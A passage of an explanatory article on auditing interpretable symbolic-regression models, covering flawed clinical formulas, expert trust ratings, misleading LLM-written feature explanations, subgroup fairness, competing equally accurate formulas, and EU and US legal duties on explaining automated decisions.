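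Another rule multiplies the score by 0.45 if the record contains both a potassium prescription and a diagnosis of low potassium. For a patient who meets the program's two main conditions, this lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.27. That should worry a clinician, because the program is meant to find people to test for primary aldosteronism, and low potassium is itself a reason to test. Aldeia and colleagues think the rule probably reflects how they sampled the patients.

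Their own figures seem at first to contradict the rule. Among patients with hypertension and unexplained low potassium, 42% had resistant hypertension, compared with 24% of the other patients with hypertension. That doesn't prove the rule wrong, because the program applies it only after counting drugs and high readings. Again, only a comparison of otherwise similar patients would show whether the rule is right.

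A reader can find one fault without any data. One rule multiplies a patient's total by 0.45 and was meant to lower the score, but it raises the score when the total is negative. For example, −0.16 becomes −0.07.

### A triage model with branches that run backwards

Aldeia and colleagues' paper on Brush includes a formula that imitates CART, the bedside score in which 12 or more points mean high risk. The formula was the smallest that met their minimum standards for accuracy. It computes a value from the table below and converts it to a probability, which is above 0.5 when the value is above zero.

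| Breaths per minute | Diastolic pressure | Other conditions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | Any | None | 1.00 |
| Under 21 | 50 or more | Heart rate 140 or more | 0.39 |
| Under 21 | 50 or more | Heart rate 110–139, aged 70 or over | 0.39 |
| Under 21 | 50 or more | Heart rate 110–139, under 70 | −5,233.87 |
| Under 21 | 50 or more | Heart rate under 110 | 1 − diastolic pressure |
| Under 21 | Under 50 | Aged 71 or over | 0.39 |
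| Under 21 | Under 50 | Aged 69 or 70 | Age − heart rate |
| Under 21 | Under 50 | Under 69 | −189.94 / oxygen saturation |

Most of the formula matches CART well. For example, CART gives 4 points for a heart rate of 110 to 139 and 9 points for being 70 or over, which add up to 13. But a reader with CART's table of points can construct hypothetical patients for whom the formula fails.

| Patient (other measurements normal) | CART points | Formula's probability |
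|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, 22 breaths per minute | 8 | 0.73 |
| Aged 70, diastolic pressure 45, heart rate 60 | 13 | Over 0.99 |
| Aged 70, diastolic pressure 45, heart rate 80 | 13 | Under 0.01 |
| Aged 50, diastolic pressure 30, oxygen saturation 97% | 13 | 0.12 |

The two 70-year-olds differ only in heart rate. In this model, the faster heart rate lowers the predicted danger from almost certain to almost none, whereas in CART a faster heart rate never lowers the score. At 71, the same patient would score 0.60 at any heart rate.

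The labels did not depend on oxygen saturation, and Aldeia and colleagues suggest that its branch may be an artefact. The branch also gets the direction of the effect wrong, since a fall in oxygen saturation from 97% to 80% lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.09. Because the branch's value is always negative, it can never flag anyone at a threshold of 0.5, even a patient with a dangerously low diastolic pressure.

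Aldeia and colleagues write that the formula mirrors "the kind of heuristic reasoning a clinician might follow". They mention the branch that subtracts heart rate from age, but not that its direction is wrong. Testing didn't expose the fault either. The formula had a balanced accuracy of 0.99, presumably because few patients reach the faulty branches. A reader can find such a fault in the formula but needs data to learn how many people it affects.

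This check was unusually easy because CART's rules are public. If the formula had predicted actual cardiac arrests, a reader would have no table of correct answers to compare it with and would have to rely on medical knowledge.

### Asking an expert which formulas to trust

De França and colleagues extended SRBench in 2024 to include an expert's judgement, and called the new version SRBench++. *ERBench* (2026), another benchmark, credits SRBench++ with introducing expert ratings of interpretability.

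Twelve algorithms entered the competition. Two failed the qualifying round because they did no better overall than linear regression, and one arrived too late for the rounds that followed. In the round with real data, the algorithms had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead, using the previous two weeks of counts and data on vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Each algorithm ran ten times, and de França and colleagues took the formula from those runs with the best R² on the test data.

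M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and one of the paper's authors, then rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each formula. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, so a low value on any of the three reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Of the eight algorithms ranked, uDSR came first with 5.75. Its formula for deaths was nearly linear, with a single interaction between variables. E2E, the pretrained transformer, came last with 2.72.

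The ranking is weak evidence of what a person gains by reading a formula, because it doesn't separate trust from accuracy and simplicity and it depends on one person. Majumder saw each formula's R², simplicity score and plots of its predictions, so a high rating may reflect a good fit more than a sensible formula. De França and colleagues acknowledge that comparing formulas is hard even for an expert, who must first decide what "interpretable" means.

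An overseer needs people to distrust a model when it is wrong, so trust is also the wrong goal. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, transparent models did not reliably help people spot errors. A useful test would be to plant faults in symbolic models, such as the reversed heart-rate branch, and count how many a clinician finds with and without seeing the formula.

### Why size is a weak proxy

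Most studies in this field measure size because a computer can count nodes. De França and colleagues point out that a short formula can be harder to understand than a long one. For example, sin(log(tan x)) has four nodes and log x + tan x × sin x has eight. A reader can look at each part of the longer formula separately, but in the shorter one x passes through three functions in turn, and few people could predict whether the result rises or falls as x increases.

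Size also depends on how the software happens to write a function. In one SRBench++ task, the algorithms had to recover

0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1

One of them, Bingo, returned

0.4 × (x₁ + 6.25) × (x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37

The two expressions are the same apart from rounding, but readers can interpret them differently. Someone who reads Bingo's version might look for a reason why 3.75 is a turning point for x₂, when the number is only a by-product of the factoring.

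Small errors in the constants can hide a simple function. For a harder task, Operon returned a formula with two square roots in the denominator, one containing the constant 0.19 and the other 0.21. If both constants were 0.2, the square roots would combine, leaving a much simpler formula that is almost exactly the correct function. Algebra software can't make this simplification because 0.19 and 0.21 are different numbers. An auditor who suspects this kind of error can round the constants and check whether the predictions change.

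Some researchers have tried to replace size with better measures of interpretability. Marco Virgolin and colleagues, for example, proposed learning the measure in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). But the worst branch in the triage model, "age − heart rate", has only three nodes and no unfamiliar functions, so any measure based only on a formula's form will rate it as very easy to read.

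### A social meaning for the tangent of age

People can also read too much into a formula, and language models now make this easier. In *SymbolLM-FE*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) used symbolic regression to find formulas in tables, then used a language model to turn the formulas into features with explanations. One of their datasets was Spaceship Titanic, an invented practice problem where the task is to predict which passengers end up in another dimension after their starship hits an anomaly.

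Symbolic regression found the formula tan(−0.607 − tan(age)). The language model's stated reasons for keeping tan(age) as a feature were that it appeared in several accurate formulas and could represent steep changes. The paper then explains that children may be rescued first and the elderly may struggle to move, so the tangent captures the doctrine of "women and children first". It is unclear which parts of this explanation came from the language model and which from Cheng and colleagues.

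Nobody is rescued in this dataset. The explanation also fails on the mathematics, because the tangent repeats every 3.14 units. If age is in years, the feature has these values:

| Age | tan(age) |
|---|---|
| 5 | −3.4 |
| 6 | −0.3 |
| 11 | −226 |
| 27 | −3.3 |
| 49 | −3.2 |
| 71 | −3.1 |

A 5-year-old gets almost the same value as adults of 27, 49 and 71, while an 11-year-old gets a very different one, so these values cannot come from a rule that puts children first.

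Other explanations in the paper have similar problems. The feature c × tan(c), where c is 1 for passengers in frozen sleep and 0 for everyone else, equals either 0 or about 1.56, so it is just c multiplied by a constant. Yet the paper presents it as evidence that the protection from frozen sleep amplifies itself. Another feature is the destination's code minus the home planet's code, which the paper interprets as the relative risk of the journey. If the codes are arbitrary labels, renumbering the planets would change the calculated risk.

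Adding all the new features raised TabPFN's accuracy on this dataset from 80.8% to 81.3%. That is evidence that some of them help a little, but not that any of the explanations is true. Cheng and colleagues argue that their method prevents hallucination because every feature can be traced to a formula that symbolic regression found, but a traceable feature can still have a wrong explanation. An auditor should test the explanation by checking what else would have to be true if it were right, such as all young children getting similar values.

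A formula may also contain variables that have nothing to do with the outcome. In another SRBench++ task, only ten of the 20 inputs mattered and the rest were random. PySR had the best overall score with

7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

Here x₂ and x₆ are random numbers, and seven of the inputs that mattered are missing. If x₂ had been called "income", most readers could have thought of a reason to include it.

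### What the text leaves out

A model's formula doesn't show how the data were prepared. In the hypertension study, a reading counted as high if systolic pressure was at least 140 or diastolic pressure at least 90. The software also removed any variable that was zero for more than 95% of patients. If a rare disease is missing from the formula, a reader can't tell whether the search discarded it as useless or the software removed it beforehand.

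The experts' hand-written rule for resistant hypertension excluded patients who already had heart failure or kidney disease, but the short list of variables that GPT-4o received for the tuned program had nothing about either condition. A reader who sees only the program might assume that GPT-4o could have used these conditions but left them out as irrelevant.

How events are counted in the data can matter even more. The program adds 0.31 to the score if a patient has at least two high readings while on three drugs, however many readings were taken. If one in ten of a patient's readings is high, the chance of at least two high readings is 8% with five readings and 61% with 20. Two people with the same blood pressure can therefore get different scores because one sees a doctor more often. The number of visits may depend on insurance, distance from the clinic, or sex.

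A model can reflect a protected trait that it never uses. In the study, 26% of Black patients had resistant hypertension, compared with 11% of white patients, so variables that predict the condition will also tend to differ by race. An auditor can test for such proxies by training a separate model to predict race or sex from the program's inputs. If that model does much better than chance, the inputs carry that information, and the auditor should compare the program's scores across racial groups or sexes among patients with the same true diagnosis.

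Readers also can't tell from the program's text which inputs are causes of resistant hypertension and which are only signs of it. The program adds 0.28 for visits while on four or more drugs. If the doctor had prescribed three drugs instead, the patient would have scored lower without being any healthier. The label has the same weakness, because a patient whose doctor never prescribes a third drug can't meet the definition. If doctors treat one group less intensively, both the program and the label will make that group look healthier than it is.

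### Results by race and sex

Aldeia and colleagues tested the GPT-4o program separately by race and sex on the 300 held-out patients. It uses neither trait.

| Group | Patients | Cases | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 70 | 26 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Black men | 37 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| White women | 97 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| White men | 69 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Other women | 16 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
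| Other men | 11 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Aldeia and colleagues conclude from AUPRC that the program does worse for Black women and white women. Both groups score 0.82, but guessing would score 0.37 for Black women and 0.18 for white women, so the equal scores don't mean equal performance. AUROC avoids this problem, and it shows the program doing slightly better for Black women than for Black men. The program does worse for white women than for white men on both measures. The larger difference in AUROC is by race, since both Black groups score below both white groups.

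All of these differences could be chance, and the last two groups have one case each, so their results mean almost nothing. Neither measure shows how many sick people in each group the program would miss, which matters most to patients. If it missed 20% of cases, the rate among Black women could be estimated only to within about 15 percentage points, because there were just 26 cases. Reading the program can't replace measuring this rate, and measuring it to within 5 points would take about 250 cases in every group. In this study, a physician had to review each chart by hand.

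### Equally accurate formulas that disagree

Readers usually see one formula, but the search could have returned others that are just as accurate (the Rashomon effect). Two models that are each right about 90% of patients may disagree about as many as 20%, because they may be wrong about different patients.

FEAT's formula and the GPT-4o program were about equally accurate on the hypertension test, but they can rank the same two patients in opposite orders. Patient P has normal blood pressure on four drugs and has seen the doctor once a year for five years. Patient Q has made many visits while on three drugs but had only one high reading on those drugs. Q's mean systolic pressure is 135, and the notes mention hypertension 50 times.

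| | FEAT's points, before the offset | GPT-4o program |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0 | 0.28 |
| Patient Q | 2.70 | 0 |

FEAT's formula ranks Q far above P, and the GPT-4o program does the reverse. P probably meets the study's definition of resistant hypertension because P takes four drugs, and Q probably doesn't. A reader can see why the models disagree from FEAT's formula, which counts visits on three drugs whether or not blood pressure was high, and gives points for a fourth drug only if the patient visits more than about once a year. Two neural networks could disagree just as much, but the reason would be harder to find.

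An auditor can measure the problem as follows:

1. Ask the developer to repeat the search with, say, 20 random seeds, each on a fresh random sample of the training data. Developers often have such runs already; Aldeia and colleagues made 50 for each setup.
2. Keep the formulas whose accuracy on held-out data is within a small margin of the best.
3. Set each formula's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of people.
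4. Run them on new patients, and record how many formulas flag each one.
5. Check whether the patients on whom the formulas split come mostly from one group.

The auditor should compare the formulas' outputs rather than their texts, because two different texts can describe the same function, as Bingo's formula showed. Testing the formulas on new patients won't reveal every disagreement between them. In an SRBench++ task, the algorithms trained on inputs between −15 and 15 and were tested on inputs up to 40. Most of their formulas did badly on the test, often worse than predicting the average. An auditor can therefore add artificial patients with rare but possible measurements, find those on whom the formulas differ most, and ask a clinician which answer is right. De França and colleagues also suggest giving users several formulas of similar accuracy, so they can judge which one behaves most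 plausibly outside the training data.

If only 11 of 20 equally accurate formulas flag a patient, the decision depends on which random seed the developer used. A hospital could send such patients to a doctor instead of relying on one formula.

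## Whether a readable model meets the legal duties

None of the rules described here requires an inherently interpretable model. The European Union, US bank regulators and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow black-box models with suitable testing and documentation. US lenders may also use them if they can give accurate reasons for each refusal. A readable formula makes most of these duties easier to meet but is rarely enough on its own.

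| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a formula contributes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Helps, but the developer still owes instructions and test results |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation (Article 86) | Start date of August 2026 apparently unchanged | Helps if the decision follows the score |
| EU data-protection law | In force, with a leading judgment from February 2025 | Helps, but a complex formula is not an explanation |
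| US reasons for refusing credit | In force, although the regulator withdrew two circulars about them in 2025 | Can supply the reasons directly if it adds up points |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Replaced in April 2026, not enforceable | Helps |
| FDA test for clinical software | Revised in January 2026 | Helps, but is irrelevant for images and urgent decisions |

### The AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. It also lists credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Annex I deals with AI embedded in products. A formula that software learned from loan data would probably count as an AI system however short it is, so a lender couldn't avoid the Act by replacing a neural network with one.

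Article 13 sets out the duties of a system's developer (the provider) to the organization that uses it (the deployer), such as a bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The provider must supply information that helps explain the output only "where applicable".

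A formula makes the output easier to interpret but supplies little of the information that Article 13 requires in the instructions for use. FEAT's hypertension formula, for example, does not include its error rate or the rule for filling in a missing calcium test result. A neural network with thorough instructions could comply with Article 13, though a court might decide that a particular network is too opaque for any deployer to interpret.

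Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A formula clearly helps them notice malfunctions. For example, an overseer with a calculator could discover that the hypertension formula, as printed, flags almost nobody. But the formula may not help with automation bias, since transparent models did not reliably help people spot errors in the experiments described earlier.

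Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date for Annex III uses as 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* lets someone significantly harmed by a decision ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most Annex III uses, including decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. A formula can supply the main elements if a bank simply follows its score, but if a loan officer also considered other factors, the bank has to explain those too.

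The start date of this right is less clear. The July amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. Steptoe's lawyers write that dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same. The right therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postpones the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

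### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

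A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to check the assessment. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her score, just as anyone can recalculate a FEAT score.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to learn which of their data the company used and how, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

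A lender that sends applicants a long evolved formula has therefore not complied. The judgment leaves open whether a short table of points would be simple enough. The Court suggested that an explanation could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is easy to work out from a short formula.

Even with a black-box neural network, a lender can run the model again with lower card balances and report whether the answer changes. Proving which change is the smallest that would alter the answer can take far too long for a large network, but the Court didn't ask for the smallest.

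A formula has a clearer advantage in a case like CK's, where the explanation she received didn't match the decision. Anyone with the formula and her data could have found the mismatch by arithmetic. The Court ruled that if the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet must explain it.

### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender must give specific, principal reasons and can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

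The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to be factors it actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

The commentary offers two ways to choose the reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed or the average for all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

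Suppose a lender adds up points for four items and requires a total of 60. An applicant scores 18 + 8 + 7 + 9 = 42, which is 18 points short. The averages in this example come from the lender's past applicants.

| Item | Applicant's record | Points (maximum) | Average of those who just passed (shortfall) | Average of all applicants (shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | One | 18 (40) | 22 (4) | 33 (15) |
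| Card balances | 80% of the limit | 8 (25) | 16 (8) | 19 (11) |
| Length of credit history | Two years | 7 (20) | 13 (6) | 14 (7) |
| Time in current job | One year | 9 (12) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| Total | | 42 (97) | 61 (19) | 76 (34) |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects card balances and length of credit history, while the second selects missed payments and card balances. The first leaves out missed payments because many people who only just pass have them too, so this applicant's record looks less unusual next to theirs. If the lender gives three reasons, both methods select the same three, but in a different order.

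Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 64 and received the loan. No other single change would have reversed the decision, since even the best score for card balances would have raised the total only to 59. Neither method identifies the missed payment as the deciding factor, and the first ranks it third. An explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would list it first.

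With a points formula, the lender can get all these answers by subtraction. A neural network has no separate points for each item, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to estimate each item's contribution. The CFPB accepts any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two above, but similarity is hard to check when the model has no points to compare. Even two accepted ways of applying SHAP can disagree.

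Additive models have this advantage more than symbolic models in general do. If an evolved formula multiplies income by time in the job, neither has points of its own, and the lender has to decide how to divide the shortfall between them. A formula's inputs can also include the output of a black box, such as a credit score the lender bought from another company. Passing on the key factors behind that score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

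The CFPB had applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately describe their real reasons. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in force. A copy checked in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, still includes a warning to lenders not to tick the closest reason on a form if it isn't the factor they used. A lender whose model is too complex to yield accurate reasons would still break the rule.

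A separate change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main parts of the change, none of which is about the duty to give reasons. One removes the disparate-impact provisions, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that disadvantaged a protected group. Lenders therefore have less legal reason under this regulation to compare results across groups.

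### Bank guidance on model risk

Bank regulators are concerned with losses from bad models, whether or not an applicant complains. For 15 years, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new version is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models.

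The regulators consider complex models inherently riskier, which favours a short formula, but they don't tell banks to avoid them. To judge whether a model's design is sound, a validator may examine its theory or, where that is impractical, use interpretability measures or compare it with other models. A bank can deploy a network and use a readable formula for that comparison. Rudin's weaker proposal would make such a comparison compulsory.

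The guidance applies to a "complex quantitative method". It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank would have a weak case for exempting a six-term formula from validation as simple arithmetic if the formula's constants came from fitting data. Skipping validation would also be unwise, since the printed hypertension formula is simple arithmetic and still has a serious fault.

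Generative AI is also outside the guidance. This presumably excludes a language model that writes a credit-scoring program but not the finished program. (The outside audits that six AI companies agreed to in 2026 concern general-purpose systems with no symbolic substitute.)

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, so more changes may follow.

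### The FDA's test for clinical software

US law exempts software that advises clinicians from the FDA's rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the criteria, which is not legally binding.

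The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, even if it is complex or proprietary. This account should describe the general method, the patients in the data and the validation results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. A black box with good documentation could therefore meet these recommendations.

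A formula covers only part of this list. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and FEAT's hypertension score serves that purpose well because they can see which conditions the patient met. The developer would still have to describe the 1,200 patients and report the share of cases missed. The software would also have to notify the doctor when it had replaced a missing calcium result with the median.

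The other criteria may be harder for a computer-discovered formula to meet. The second requires the inputs to be medical information whose relevance to care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. Blood pressure easily qualifies. The number of times the notes mention hypertension may not, and a high calcium reading may not either, because its link to the condition is indirect. A developer has to justify six inputs for the formula, compared with up to 331 for the random forest.

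Some software counts as a device however readable it is. Software that analyses a medical image or a continuous signal fails the first criterion, so a Kartezio pipeline that outlines tumours would be a device even if a pathologist could follow every step. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's examples include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Software that warns of cardiac arrest by calculating a bedside score such as CART would probably fail too, even though a nurse can add up the points by hand.

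The 2022 version of the guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving the limit leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Software that fails the test is still allowed, but it remains a medical device, and the developer has to meet whatever device requirements apply. Because the exemption reduces regulation for reviewable software, it may give developers a stronger incentive to build such software than a duty to explain would.

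### Trade secrets

Even a readable model may be unavailable to the people it affects. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK anything more because of a trade secret. Austrian law supported this position, generally denying access to personal data where access would reveal a business secret.

The Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Because the authority's staff have a duty of confidentiality, an official may be able to check a formula that the applicant never sees.

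US rules mostly avoid the conflict by requiring less disclosure. A lender has to name the factors behind a refusal but not their weights, so it can keep its formula secret. A bank that buys a model might not receive the code, but regulators still expect it to learn about the model's design, data and performance, and to have someone validate it. The bank could reasonably ask for the formula before buying, since a validator can do much more with six terms and their weights than with a vendor's summary.

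Short formulas are also harder to keep secret than networks. A weighted sum of six inputs plus an offset has seven unknown numbers, and seven customers who pooled their exact inputs and scores could usually solve for all of them. Cut-offs make this harder, but a competitor with a few hundred scored cases could probably still approximate the formula. A company that sells scores therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a model that is difficult to copy, even where a readable one would be as accurate.
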